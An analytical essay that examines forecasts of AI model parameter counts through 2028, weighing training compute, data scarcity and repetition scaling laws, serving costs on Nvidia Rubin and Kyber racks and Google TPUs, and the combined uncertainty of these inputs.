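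Both percentages are shares of spending and only roughly indicate shares of computing operations. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a large training run, so final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending. However, serving models has used a growing share of OpenAI's compute, which lowers the share going to final runs. Research and development took about $5 billion of the company's $6.8 billion in compute spending in 2024, but only about half of the total in 2025.

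### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

A company with more compute doesn't always train a larger model. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was probably the first model in the series trained with less compute than its immediate predecessor. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the earlier trend. That is nearly the amount Nesov assumes for 2026.

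Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then they learned to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, which made post-training a much better use of extra compute. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, a model could reach the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate and depends on the benchmark.

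OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but that would have required more experiments on a model slow and expensive to run, and more high-quality tasks to train it on. The company was also under pressure from competitors. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

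Such savings run out quickly. Post-training compute was growing by perhaps 10x every four months. At that rate, if it starts at 1% of pretraining compute, it reaches the same level in eight months. Once the two are equal, tripling post-training compute doubles total training compute. For this reason, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

The episode also shows that the best model can use far less compute than the largest training run. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, although the largest runs were growing 5x a year. Forecasting the size of the most capable model from the compute trend therefore requires assuming that it will come from one of the largest runs.

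### Whether reinforcement learning takes compute from pretraining

If a developer has a fixed training budget, more reinforcement learning leaves less for pretraining. Epoch AI thought that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. If the two triplings were always equally useful, the best split of the budget would be half and half. Pretraining compute would then fall by half once, and afterwards both would grow with the budget.

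Halving the compute of Nesov's 2028 run would reduce the model's active parameters from 7.9 trillion to 4.7 trillion, and its total parameters from 240 trillion to about 140 trillion. If reinforcement learning used 90% of the compute, the total would be about 42 trillion.

In practice, pretraining and reinforcement learning compete less directly for compute. Nesov's pretraining run uses 3 GW for three months, after which the developer can use the same chips for reinforcement learning. He also expects developers to pretrain the 2028 model on Blackwell chips. That would leave the newer Rubin racks, which read memory faster, for generating text, including during reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning may then delay the release or leave less compute for experiments, without changing the model's size.

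It is less clear whether reinforcement learning favours a larger or a smaller base model. A smaller model generates practice attempts with less compute, which Epoch AI gives as one reason why new reasoning methods first appeared in relatively small models. But reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to learn from, and a larger model may occasionally solve hard problems that a smaller one never does. Developers can also reuse an expensive base model, which spreads the cost of pretraining over several products. Nesov thinks OpenAI did this by turning the base model of GPT-4o into o3 and later into GPT-5.1. No experiment at frontier scale settles the question, so it is reasonable to treat the effect on size as unknown.

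### How much text is available

Nesov's limit of 200 trillion unique tokens is an assumption. Available estimates are of the same order of magnitude but cover different kinds of data. Longterm Wiki cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality training data, which developers would exhaust between 2026 and 2032. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* puts the unfiltered text collected by the web archive Common Crawl before 2023 at about 240 trillion tokens.

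Developers discard much of the web before training. If half of Nesov's 200 trillion tokens are text and the rest are images, sound and video, a developer who relied on that archive alone for text would have to keep about 42% of it. FineWeb, a filtered collection of web text, has about 15 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion. Books, code, newer web pages and private data add to the supply, but 200 trillion tokens is more than five times what Alibaba used, so the figure looks optimistic for good-quality text.

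A smaller supply makes the projected model larger, because Nesov assumes developers would respond to a shortage partly by adding parameters. With 100 trillion unique tokens, the 2028 model would have about 11 trillion active parameters instead of 7.9 trillion, and with 400 trillion tokens it would have 5.6 trillion. This holds only if the developer still uses the full compute budget. A developer who expects little from a run that is short of text might choose a cheaper one.

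### What repeated text is worth

The usual reference for repetition is *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues. They found that about four passes over the same text are nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text. In their law, repeated tokens lose value exponentially:

effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeated tokens lose value. For example, if R* is 15, four passes over the same text are worth 3.7U fresh tokens, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 16U.

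Lovelace and colleagues object that this law can only flatten out, whereas in their experiments too many passes made models worse. These are the experiments that Nesov appears to rely on when he splits a shortage equally between repetition and a larger model. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes. Their simplest law counts repeated tokens as fresh but adds a penalty:

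loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U

D includes the repeated tokens, and P measures how strongly a training method overfits (memorises its training text and predicts new text less well). The penalty grows with the number of passes and with the size of the model relative to its unique text. In the more detailed version of the law, each further pass does more damage than the last, so beyond a certain amount of compute the best choice is a larger model with fewer passes.

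To test this advice, they trained the model that each law recommended. The numbers in brackets are perplexities, which measure how badly a model predicts new text, so lower is better. The last column applies Nesov's equal split, starting from 20 tokens per parameter, and nobody trained the models in that column.

| Unique tokens, compute | Chinchilla law | Muennighoff's law | Lovelace's law | Equal split |
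|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250M, 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 280M, 12 passes (25.3) | 500M, 7 passes (23.9) | 700M, 5 passes (22.9) | 820M, 4 passes |
| 500M, 1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 390M, 8 passes (19.0) | 550M, 6 passes (18.7) | 700M, 5 passes (18.5) | 980M, 3.4 passes |
| 500M, 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 700M, 10 passes (20.4) | 950M, 7 passes (19.3) | 2.2B, 3 passes (17.7) | 1.65B, 4 passes |

The largest recommended model performed best each time. Following the Chinchilla law gave a worse model in the last row than in the row above, despite twice the compute. The equal split gives a size within a factor of 1.4 of what Lovelace's law recommends, too large in the first two rows and too small in the third. At least for small models, it is a better rough rule than Nesov's cautious wording suggests.

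Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended the opposite, smaller models with more passes over the data. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study's use of constants from Hoffmann and colleagues rather than constants fitted to its own runs. The Hoffmann constants explain only 71% of the variation among runs without repeated data, while refitted constants explain 99%. With the refitted constants, the two analyses agree.

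Two results complicate the use of the equal split for 2028. First, Chai and Xiong find that a model trained on more tokens per parameter can make more passes over its data before repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones, and that model size hardly affects this number of passes. Nesov's 2028 model sees 53 tokens per active parameter, against about 120 for his 2026 model, so it should benefit less from repetition, which favours a larger model and fewer passes.

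The second is that a developer can reduce overfitting by changing the training method. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists such changes alongside more passes and larger models as ways to use extra compute. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay reduced P by about 70%. This reduction makes more passes worthwhile and the best model smaller.

The overfitting penalty comes from experiments on dense models only, so it is unclear whether to use active or total parameters when applying it to an MoE model. Nesov's 2028 model has 0.04 active parameters and 1.2 total parameters per unique token. If overfitting depends on total parameters, the penalty is 30 times as large, and high sparsity becomes much less attractive when text is scarce.

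### How many tokens each parameter needs

Hoffmann and colleagues' ratio of 20 tokens per parameter and the ratio of 40 in Meta's Llama 3 report are for dense models. For sparse models, Nesov uses 120 tokens per parameter at 8x sparsity and 240 at 30x.

The ratio may also change with compute (C). In the Chinchilla formula, the best ratio is proportional to C^((α − β)/(α + β)), so it stays constant only if the exponents for parameters (α) and data (β) are equal. Nesov holds it constant, while the commenter who recommends the Farseer law expects it to rise. The commenter concedes that a Chinchilla formula explains 99.2% of the variation in Farseer's experiments, and isn't sure Farseer is the right replacement because it has nine adjustable constants to Chinchilla's five. Lovelace and colleagues add that the ratio differs between studies that use different data and training methods.

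The dense ratio doubled over a 68-fold increase in compute, from about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for Chinchilla to 4 × 10²⁵ for Meta's figure. If this were a trend, the dense ratio at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would be about 110, and the ratio for a model with 30x sparsity would be about 670. Exponents of 0.35 and 0.25 would be enough to produce such a trend. This is only an illustration, because it rests on two points from different datasets.

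The table shows the active size that each ratio gives for a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP:

| Source of the ratio | Tokens per active parameter | Active size with unlimited text | Active size with 200T unique tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, dense | 20 | 12.9T | 14.7T |
| Llama 3, dense | 40 | 9.1T | 12.3T |
| Nesov, 8x sparsity | 120 | 5.3T | 9.4T |
| Nesov, 30x sparsity | 240 | 3.7T | 7.9T |
| 30x sparsity, ratio rising with compute | 670 | 2.2T | 6.1T |

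The choice of ratio changes the active size almost sixfold if text is unlimited, but only 2.4-fold if there are 200 trillion unique tokens. The dispute over the ratio therefore matters much less if Nesov is right about the shortage of text.

### What would make sizes stall

Slow construction is the simplest possibility. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so the sites for a 2028 run must already be under construction or start very soon. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026 and should exceed 9 GW by 2029. If a developer's new sites came a year late, its 2028 run would have the 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP that Nesov assumes for 2027, which gives about 96 trillion total parameters at 30x sparsity.

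Funding could limit compute growth before construction does. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) includes a conservative scenario in which developers finish the clusters they are building, disappointing progress discourages larger ones, and investment levels off. Compute would then grow mainly because chips improve, at about 1.5x a year for the same money. Two years of growth at that rate from Nesov's 2026 run would give 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for about 18 trillion total parameters at 8x sparsity or 55 trillion at 30x. Both are above his 10 trillion for 2026, although most of the increase to 55 trillion would come from sparsity.

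Synthetic data could hold sizes down even as spending rises. Suppose a developer has 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 and spends half of it generating text. The other half could train a model with 2.6 trillion active parameters on 630 trillion tokens, the best ratio of tokens to parameters at 30x sparsity. Of those tokens, 430 trillion would be synthetic. The half spent on generation would be enough for a model of the same size to produce more than four tokens for every one kept. The trained model would have about 80 trillion total parameters, a third of Nesov's 240 trillion, because the developer would no longer need a larger model to make up for missing text.

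The calculation assumes that the selected synthetic text is as useful as fresh human text. If it is less useful, the benefit shrinks and more parameters become worthwhile again. But in subjects where a developer can reliably check its synthetic text, such as mathematics or programming, it could come fairly close to the calculated result.

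## Whether very large models will be affordable to serve

Published estimates of the cost of serving a model with 100 trillion parameters or more vary widely. Erdil estimated $3,000 per million output tokens for a 100-trillion-parameter model on 2024 hardware, at 10 to 20 tokens a second. Nesov thinks the 240-trillion-parameter model he projects for 2028 could sell for $165 per million output tokens and $33 per million input tokens, at 80 tokens a second or more. His figure for output tokens is about one-eighteenth of Erdil's, though his model is 2.4 times as large.

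Erdil's figure appears to be a break-even cost, with H200 chips at $3 an hour, while Nesov's is a price that he thinks could leave a gross margin of more than 70%. At a margin of exactly 70%, Nesov's cost would be about $50, one sixtieth of Erdil's.

### Why the figures are so far apart

| | Erdil, 2024 | Nesov, 2028 | How firm the inputs are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 100T | 240T | Both models are hypothetical |
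| Active parameters | about 12.5T at 8x sparsity | 7.9T | Assumed |
| Peak speed per die | 2 × 10¹⁵ at 8 bits | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ at 4 bits | Chip specifications |
| Scale-up system | 8 chips, 1.1 TB | 144 packages, 110 TB | Only the smaller one is on sale |
| Profit margin | none | perhaps over 70% | Assumed |

Erdil's model is GPT-4 scaled up about fifty times. If GPT-4 uses an eighth of its parameters for each token, as Nesov assumes, Erdil's model has 12.5 trillion active parameters, 1.6 times as many as the 2028 model. Chips make a bigger difference. A Rubin die is 4.4 times as fast as an H200 at 8 bits. It is twice as fast again at 4 bits, which the H200 does not support for arithmetic. Together, the 2028 model's fewer active parameters and the faster chips cut the chip time needed for arithmetic by a factor of about 14.

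That leaves a factor of about 4 between the two costs, or about 9 if an hour on a Rubin die costs twice as much as an hour on an H200. Closing this gap requires keeping the chips busier, and Erdil's figure leaves plenty of room for that. At $3 an hour, $3,000 per million output tokens pays for 1,000 chip-hours, or 3.6 seconds of one chip's time per token. The arithmetic for 12.5 trillion active parameters takes 12.5 milliseconds at peak speed, about a third of 1% of that time. The chips would spend nearly all the rest reading memory and waiting for data from each other.

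Small servers likely make very large models slow to serve. At 8 bits, the weights of a 100-trillion-parameter model fill about 89 eight-chip H200 servers. If a request had to go through these servers one after another, each full pass would take 2.7 seconds, and the model would generate about one token a second even with speculative decoding. Reaching 10 to 20 tokens a second would require splitting each layer across many servers, and the network between servers is much slower than the links inside them. Nesov's 2028 model would need only two Kyber racks, and each pass would take about 20 ms.

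Serving the 2028 model would cost roughly $7 per million output tokens if each of the 1,152 dies in the two racks costs $3 an hour, or $13 if each costs $6. DeepSeek-V3 stores 70 KB of KV cache per token of text. If the cache grows with the square root of active parameters, the upper end of what Nesov expects, the 2028 model needs about 1 MB per token. The two racks have about 100 TB left for the cache, enough for nearly 1,000 requests with 100,000 tokens of text each. The estimate assumes that each request generates 150 tokens a second.

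This cost assumes ideal conditions, with every slot in use and no delays from networking or arithmetic, but it is well below the $50 that Nesov's price allows. With a million tokens per request, the racks could handle only about 100 requests at once, and the cost would rise above that limit, to between $65 and $130.

### How Nesov gets to $165

Nesov's own calculation starts from a current price. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens for Claude Mythos 5, twice the price of Claude Opus 4.6. He supposes that Mythos 5 is the 10-trillion-parameter model of his 2026 projection, with 1.3 trillion active parameters, and adjusts its price in three steps:

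- The 2028 model has about 6 times as many active parameters, so reading a token takes 6 times the arithmetic.
- A Rubin die does 3.5 times as much 4-bit arithmetic as a GB200 die, but its time costs about 1.9 times as much, because it draws more power and the data centre costs perhaps 20% more per gigawatt. Each operation is then 1.8 times cheaper.
- Dividing 6 by 1.8 gives 3.3, which turns $10 into $33. Output tokens stay at five times the price of input tokens, or $165.

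The speeds and the Mythos 5 price are firm, but the size of Mythos 5 is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. Li's recall test put Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model of the same generation, at about 3.5 trillion parameters. If Mythos 5 were that size, with 8x sparsity, it would have 440 billion active parameters. The 2028 model would then need 18 times as much arithmetic per token as Mythos 5, and the same calculation would give a price of about $100 for input and $500 for output.

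Recent chip prices also cast doubt on the second step. Rental rates for Nvidia's B300 chips have risen by more than 60% since their introduction, and customers renewing leases on the older Hopper chips have agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, cited in Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) adds that demand exceeds supply and that Nvidia plans new pricing in its next fiscal year to recover higher component costs. If chip time in 2028 costs 60% more than Nesov assumes, the $165 figure would rise to about $265.

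His assumed profit margin, by contrast, means the price could be lower. He considers 70% plausible for Opus 4.6 and reasons that Mythos 5, at twice the price, should have at least as high a margin because it probably has at most twice as many active parameters. A developer under pressure from competitors could therefore charge much less than $165. In principle, it could even sell output at cost and profit from input, since most tokens are input.

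### The racks available in December 2026

Nvidia is now delivering Rubin at large scale. It confirmed in November that its 72-package Rubin rack had shipped, and it earned nearly $20 billion from the platform in the quarter to 25 October, the first quarter with production shipments. Racks are running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud. Sales of Blackwell Ultra, the generation that includes the GB300, were still growing in that quarter.

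Nvidia's Ian Buck said the company was making more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month, according to *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*, an automatically written MarketBeat summary. At Nesov's figure of 225 kW per rack, the racks made in a year at that pace would draw 2.7 GW.

A pod of 256 Ironwood chips, Google's seventh-generation tensor processing units (TPUs), has about 50 TB of HBM, two and a half times as much as an Oberon rack. The table applies Nesov's serving limit (the largest model a system can serve at 4 bits per weight and 80 tokens a second) to these systems and to the reported versions of Rubin Ultra. The two-die rows assume that each die has as much memory as it would have had in the four-die design.

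| System | Status | HBM | Systems in the pipeline | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 Oberon | in volume | 20 TB | 1 | 20T |
| Rubin Oberon | in volume | 20 TB | 4 | 83T |
| Ironwood, 256 chips | in use | 50 TB | 1 | about 50T |
| Rubin Ultra Oberon, two dies | 2027, reported | 28 TB | 4 | 110T |
| Rubin Ultra Kyber, two dies | 2028, reported | 55 TB | 4 | 220T |
| Rubin Ultra Kyber, four dies | reportedly cancelled | 110 TB | 4 | 442T |

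The Ironwood figure assumes that a pod reads its memory about as fast as a Blackwell rack. Google also links Ironwood chips in much larger groups, so the figure is not an upper limit for Google.

### What happened to the Kyber rack

Nesov's serving limit of 442 trillion parameters for 2028 depends on Nvidia's Rubin Ultra chip and Kyber rack, both of which have reportedly had problems. Nvidia originally planned to launch Kyber, drawing 600 kW, in the second half of 2027, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*. Shilov, in *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray, the world's first AI GPU*, described a rack with 144 packages, each with four compute dies and 1 TB of memory.

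*Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026) reported at the end of June 2026 that Nvidia had dropped the four-die chip over manufacturing concerns. According to Hardwareluxx's *Probleme beim Packaging* (2026), the suspected cause is that the large package warps during production, so some dies lose contact with the wiring beneath them. The four-die version was to have twice as many memory stacks as Rubin. A Kyber rack with 144 two-die packages would therefore have about half the memory that Nesov assumes, unless Nvidia adds memory another way.

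A week later, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber will not ship with Rubin Ultra, which is the report one of Nesov's commenters cites. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) summarises the firm's posts, which put the delay at more than 12 months. The cause is the midplane, a circuit board that carries every link between chips in the rack. Trade analyses describe a board with 78 layers and an area close to a square metre. A version of the rack with ordinary wiring would need more than 20,000 cables.

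SemiAnalysis also said that Nvidia had cancelled its fallback, two Oberon racks bolted back to back. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* reports that cloud customers had objected to the fallback's "odd design and heavy operational burden". The Decoder lists three planned sizes for Rubin Ultra systems, with 72, 144 and 576 chips. SemiAnalysis says only the smallest is likely to be available in quantity in 2027, because the largest relies on optical links that are not yet mature.

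Nvidia has not confirmed any of this. It told Tom's Hardware "Our roadmap is intact" and did not say whether it meant the original schedule or a revised one. Kress said in November that the roadmap was on track. Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact on Nvidia's long-term rack*, quotes Taiwanese suppliers who expect little effect on Nvidia's chip roadmap or market position. That is compatible with a late rack, since Nvidia could sell just as many chips in Oberon racks. A delay to 2028 is the best-supported account, but it rests on one research firm. (Nvidia's "Kyber Galaxy", due in 2027, is an Oberon-sized Rubin system for use in orbit, so its launch will not settle the question.)

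If SemiAnalysis is right, the largest Nvidia systems widely available in 2028 will be Oberon racks with Rubin or Rubin Ultra chips. At 8x sparsity, Nesov's 2028 training run would produce a model with 75 trillion total parameters, which four Rubin racks can still serve at the target speed. Four Rubin Ultra racks could serve about 110 trillion parameters, which corresponds to a sparsity of roughly 12x.

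A developer could also run the full 240-trillion-parameter model on nine Rubin Ultra Oberon racks. A pass would take about 61 ms, which allows just under 50 tokens a second. Under the assumptions used above for two Kyber racks, a million output tokens would cost $17 to $35, about 2.7 times as much as on those racks. A Kyber delay would make a model of this size slower and more expensive to serve, but would not rule it out. It would also give developers a reason to choose the smaller version, because going from 8x to 30x sparsity brings only a modest benefit.

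The size limit also depends on memory speed, which is uncertain. Nvidia's 2025 specification gave the Kyber rack a total bandwidth of 4.6 petabytes a second. With 1 TB in each of 144 packages, reading all the memory once would take about 31 ms. A model could then use only one rack and still meet Nesov's target, which would limit it to about 145 trillion parameters. Nesov expects the memory chips to be nearly twice as fast as the 2025 specification implies by the time Rubin Ultra ships, and Rubin's memory is already faster than the industry standard requires.

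### From the first racks to a flagship model

Even when new racks arrive on time, larger models don't follow immediately. Microsoft had its first GB200 rack running in October 2024 (Lockwood, 2026, *GTC 2026 recap*). OpenAI released GPT-5.2, partly trained on such racks, in December 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model trained entirely on them, in February 2026. This lag of 14 to 16 months includes training and testing, so it is only a rough guide to how soon a developer can serve a large model on new racks.

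The delay in serving comes from the number of racks needed. A few racks can run a demonstration, but serving a flagship model to all its users at peak hours takes many more. Equipping 1 GW of data centre takes about 4,400 Rubin racks, more than four months of Nvidia's entire output at 1,000 a month, and many customers share that output. Until enough racks are in place, a developer that designs a model for them has to ration access or run part of the service on older hardware at a higher cost. Nesov allows about a year for this delay.

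The lag may be getting shorter. Nvidia says its largest cloud customers brought Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time they needed for Grace Blackwell. It has also introduced prewired units of seven racks, which Buck said could cut deployment at a prepared site from about six months to 14 days. Both improvements are partly due to Rubin using the existing Oberon rack. Kyber has a new layout, a new midplane and more than twice the power draw, so its rollout may be more like GB200's. If Kyber ships during 2028 and the one-year rule holds, there will be enough racks for a flagship model in 2029.

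### Who gains if Nvidia's larger racks slip

SemiAnalysis thinks a delay to Nvidia's next servers would give Google and AMD an opening, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*. Google has the longest record with rack-scale systems. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) note in *Vera Rubin* that its TPUs were already working at that scale before Nvidia's GB200. Amazon and AMD now have rack-scale systems too.

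Nesov wrote in the spring of 2026 that TPUs would keep an advantage for models with tens of trillions of parameters until 2028. His later calculation weakens that claim, because it gives a pipeline of four Rubin racks a higher limit on model size than a single 256-chip Ironwood pod. The pod is still simpler and probably cheaper to use, since a 30-trillion-parameter model fits in one pod with 35 TB left for the cache, while one Oberon rack would have only 5 TB left.

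Even if the Kyber report is accurate, the delay matters only for models above about 80 trillion parameters. Nesov projects 30 trillion for the largest models of 2027, and two Rubin racks can serve a model of that size comfortably. The report therefore doesn't support the argument, made by the commenter who cited it, that OpenAI would be unable to compete with the large models of Google and Anthropic until Nvidia's Feynman generation.

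The argument also assumes a clearer hardware split between developers than exists. Google buys Rubin racks for its cloud business and also sells its own TPU systems, which contributed to 103% revenue growth at Google Cloud in the third quarter. Anthropic uses both TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Nesov guesses that Anthropic sized Opus 4 for Trainium 2 racks, at perhaps 3 trillion parameters. He thinks a 10-trillion-parameter model on the same racks would be inefficient but "not a disaster".

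### What buyers pay for

A price of $165 per million output tokens would be high but not unprecedented. It is 2.75 times what OpenAI charged for the original GPT-4 and 6.6 times the $25 that Anthropic charges for Opus 4.6. The closest precedent, GPT-4.5, is discouraging. OpenAI charged $150 for it, then withdrew it from its developer service in July 2025, less than five months after release, and directed customers to the much cheaper GPT-4.1. Nesov notes that OpenAI also never released a reasoning version of GPT-4.5, even after there were more GB200 racks to serve it cheaply.

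GPT-4.5 lost to cheaper models that were about as good for most work, as Erdil's argument about customers' budgets predicts. But a large model served on suitable racks and trained with the reinforcement learning that GPT-4.5 lacked could do better.

Mythos 5 is a more recent example with a lower price. Anthropic charges twice as much for it as for Opus 4.6, so it expects some customers to pay more for a better model. The higher price suggests that Mythos 5 is larger but doesn't prove it, since a developer can also charge more when a model is better or chips are scarce.

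Whether customers would accept another large price increase depends on the task. One commenter estimates that Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which ran on Opus 4.6, cost about $22 an hour each. If the 2028 model used the same number of tokens at 6.6 times the price, an hour would cost about $145. The commenter says Anthropic's human researchers earn $350,000 to $800,000 a year, or about $190 to $435 an hour. At Erdil's $3,000 per million output tokens, the same hour of automated research could cost around $2,600. Nesov's price would therefore suit research and other highly paid work, but not a service that answers everyday questions.

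Token prices across the market fell by nearly 60% between May and November 2026, Kress told investors. Lior Prosor of the venture fund Deep33 told Observer that buyers use more tokens when prices fall. Growing use of cheap tokens fits Erdil's expectation that customers will spend their budgets on more reasoning by moderately sized models.

The fall in prices is hard to interpret because the cost of renting chips rose. A company that pays 60% more for its chips and earns 60% less per token has to get four times as many tokens from each chip to keep its margin. Part of the rise in rents may have come before May, so the true factor could be smaller. Better software, larger batches or a shift to models with fewer active parameters could account for such a gain. Only the last would mean that the models in use had become smaller, and even then their total parameter counts might not have changed.

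High chip rents more clearly make very large models harder to justify. A chip serving a very large model cannot serve a smaller one at the same time, so when customers compete for every available chip, the larger model has to bring in more revenue to justify using it. This pressure will ease if supply catches up with demand by 2028.

### Evidence that would favour each side

The strongest evidence for Erdil's view would be a developer withdrawing or restricting another flagship because of its cost after suitable racks are available in volume. A cheaper model taking most of a flagship's customers within a few months would also support that view, particularly if they were using the flagship for difficult work. The best evidence for Nesov's view would be a model priced at $50 or more per million output tokens that keeps its share of use for a year while cheaper models improve.

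Google's releases could show whether hardware or demand is limiting model size. Google can already serve models with tens of trillions of parameters on its own chips, so it doesn't need Nvidia's Kyber racks. If it sells such a model in 2027 and its competitors follow once they have the racks, memory was the main obstacle. If Google still sells only models of a few trillion parameters, larger Nvidia racks alone are unlikely to change model sizes much.

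## How wide the uncertainty is

Nesov's projection of 240 trillion parameters for 2028 depends on four inputs, and errors in them multiply. With C for training compute, r for the best number of tokens per active parameter and U for the supply of unique tokens, his assumptions reduce to two lines:

active parameters = (C/6)^(3/4) × r^(−1/4) × U^(−1/2)

total parameters = sparsity factor × active parameters

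This only rearranges Nesov's steps. It multiplies the compute-optimal size, (C/6r)^(1/2), by (C × r/6)^(1/4) / U^(1/2), which is the square root of the shortfall in text.

For 2028, C is 2 × 10²⁸, r is 240 and U is 200 trillion. The formula gives 7.9 trillion active parameters, or 236 trillion total parameters at 30x sparsity, which Nesov rounds to 240 trillion. The formula applies only when training text is scarce. Otherwise, the number of active parameters is (C/6r)^(1/2).

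The exponents determine how much an error in each input changes the estimated model size. If compute is twice as high as expected, the model is 1.7 times as large. Doubling the amount of text makes it about 29% smaller, while doubling the ratio r makes it only 16% smaller. Doubling the sparsity factor multiplies the total by about 1.8 rather than 2, because a sparser model also has a higher r.

### Changing one input at a time

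Each row below starts from the 2028 case. The last two columns apply if Kyber racks arrive too late for 2028 models, as SemiAnalysis expects. They show whether four of the smaller Oberon racks could still serve the model at 4 bits per weight and 80 tokens a second.

| Case | Active | Total | Four Rubin racks (limit 83T) | Four Rubin Ultra racks (limit 110T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov's inputs | 7.9T | 240T | no | no |
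| 8x sparsity, with r = 120 | 9.4T | 75T | yes | yes |
| A third of the compute | 3.5T | 104T | no | barely |
| Twice the unique text | 5.6T | 170T | no | no |
| All three changes | 3.0T | 24T | yes | yes |

In the last row, the developer has 400 trillion tokens and the model needs 365 trillion, so the ordinary compute-optimal formula applies. None of the three changes is extreme. The disclosed models with the most parameters are sparser than 8x, but Nesov uses 8x for the closed models of 2026 and 2027. A third of the compute is close to what he assumes for 2027, so a one-year delay would be enough to reduce compute that much.

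Making any two of the changes also brings the model under the limit for four Rubin racks. The model has 33 trillion total parameters with low sparsity and less compute, 53 trillion with low sparsity and more text, and 73 trillion with less compute and more text. A delay to the Kyber rack therefore matters only if most of Nesov's other assumptions hold.

The last row assumes three errors in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some will usually cancel, and the standard way to combine them is to add the squares of their logarithms and take the square root. The three changes reduce the total by factors of 3.2, 2.3 and 1.4. Combined this way, they reduce it by a factor of about 4.3, compared with about 10 if all three occur in full. That would put the low end near 55 trillion rather than 24 trillion.

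But the errors are probably not independent. A fall in investment would both reduce training compute and slow purchases of large racks, which would limit sparsity. The low end is then closer to 24 trillion than the calculation for independent errors suggests.

If the errors go in the other direction, serving hardware limits the model's size. With three times the compute and half the text, the formula gives about 760 trillion parameters. Even the original four-die Kyber design would have limited a model to 442 trillion, and the two-die version now reported would limit it to about 220 trillion, slightly below Nesov's central figure of 240 trillion. A developer could exceed these limits by accepting slower output or using more racks, but 240 trillion is still near the top of the plausible range for a widely sold model.

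### The rule for sharing out a shortage

The table leaves out how developers would cover the 2028 shortfall, an assumption that matters more than any single input in it. If they only repeated text, the model would train on its text 4.5 times and have 3.7 trillion active and 112 trillion total parameters. If they only enlarged the model, it would train on the text once and have 4.5 times as many parameters, with 16.7 trillion active and 500 trillion total. The equal split lies between these results.

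Respectable evidence supports the smaller model. Muennighoff and colleagues found about four passes over the data almost harmless, and *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) notes that useful gains in their experiments continued to roughly 16 passes and ended at 40. If so, a developer in 2028 could cover almost the whole shortfall by repeating data. Lovelace and colleagues instead recommend a larger model with fewer passes.

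Research from the autumn has not resolved this. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) cites a concurrent study in which the preferred number of passes over the data rises slightly with model size when tokens per parameter are held fixed. The paper suggests that the answer therefore depends on the training budget. Nobody has published such a test near the scale of a 2028 training run.

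Nesov has changed his mind about the rule. In an earlier calculation for 2 GW of Rubin chips, he estimated about 10 trillion active and 160 trillion total parameters. The run needed 1,200 trillion tokens, of which perhaps 250 trillion would be unique, and he thought developers could probably manage without a bigger model. Under his later rule, the same compute and text would produce a model with about 350 trillion parameters.

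### Scoring earlier forecasts on public sizes

The accuracy of past forecasts would be the best guide to how far off the current ones may be. But few past forecasts of parameter counts can be checked, mostly because the leading developers keep the actual counts secret.

The post-GPT-3 trend line is the easiest to check. It projected about 8 trillion parameters for December 2024, 12 times the size of the largest open-weight model released that month. That was clearly far too high for models whose sizes are public, and also for the popular closed models if Erdil estimated them correctly. It may have been nearly right for the largest model anyone had trained, because Nesov thinks GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released two months later, had around 7 trillion parameters.

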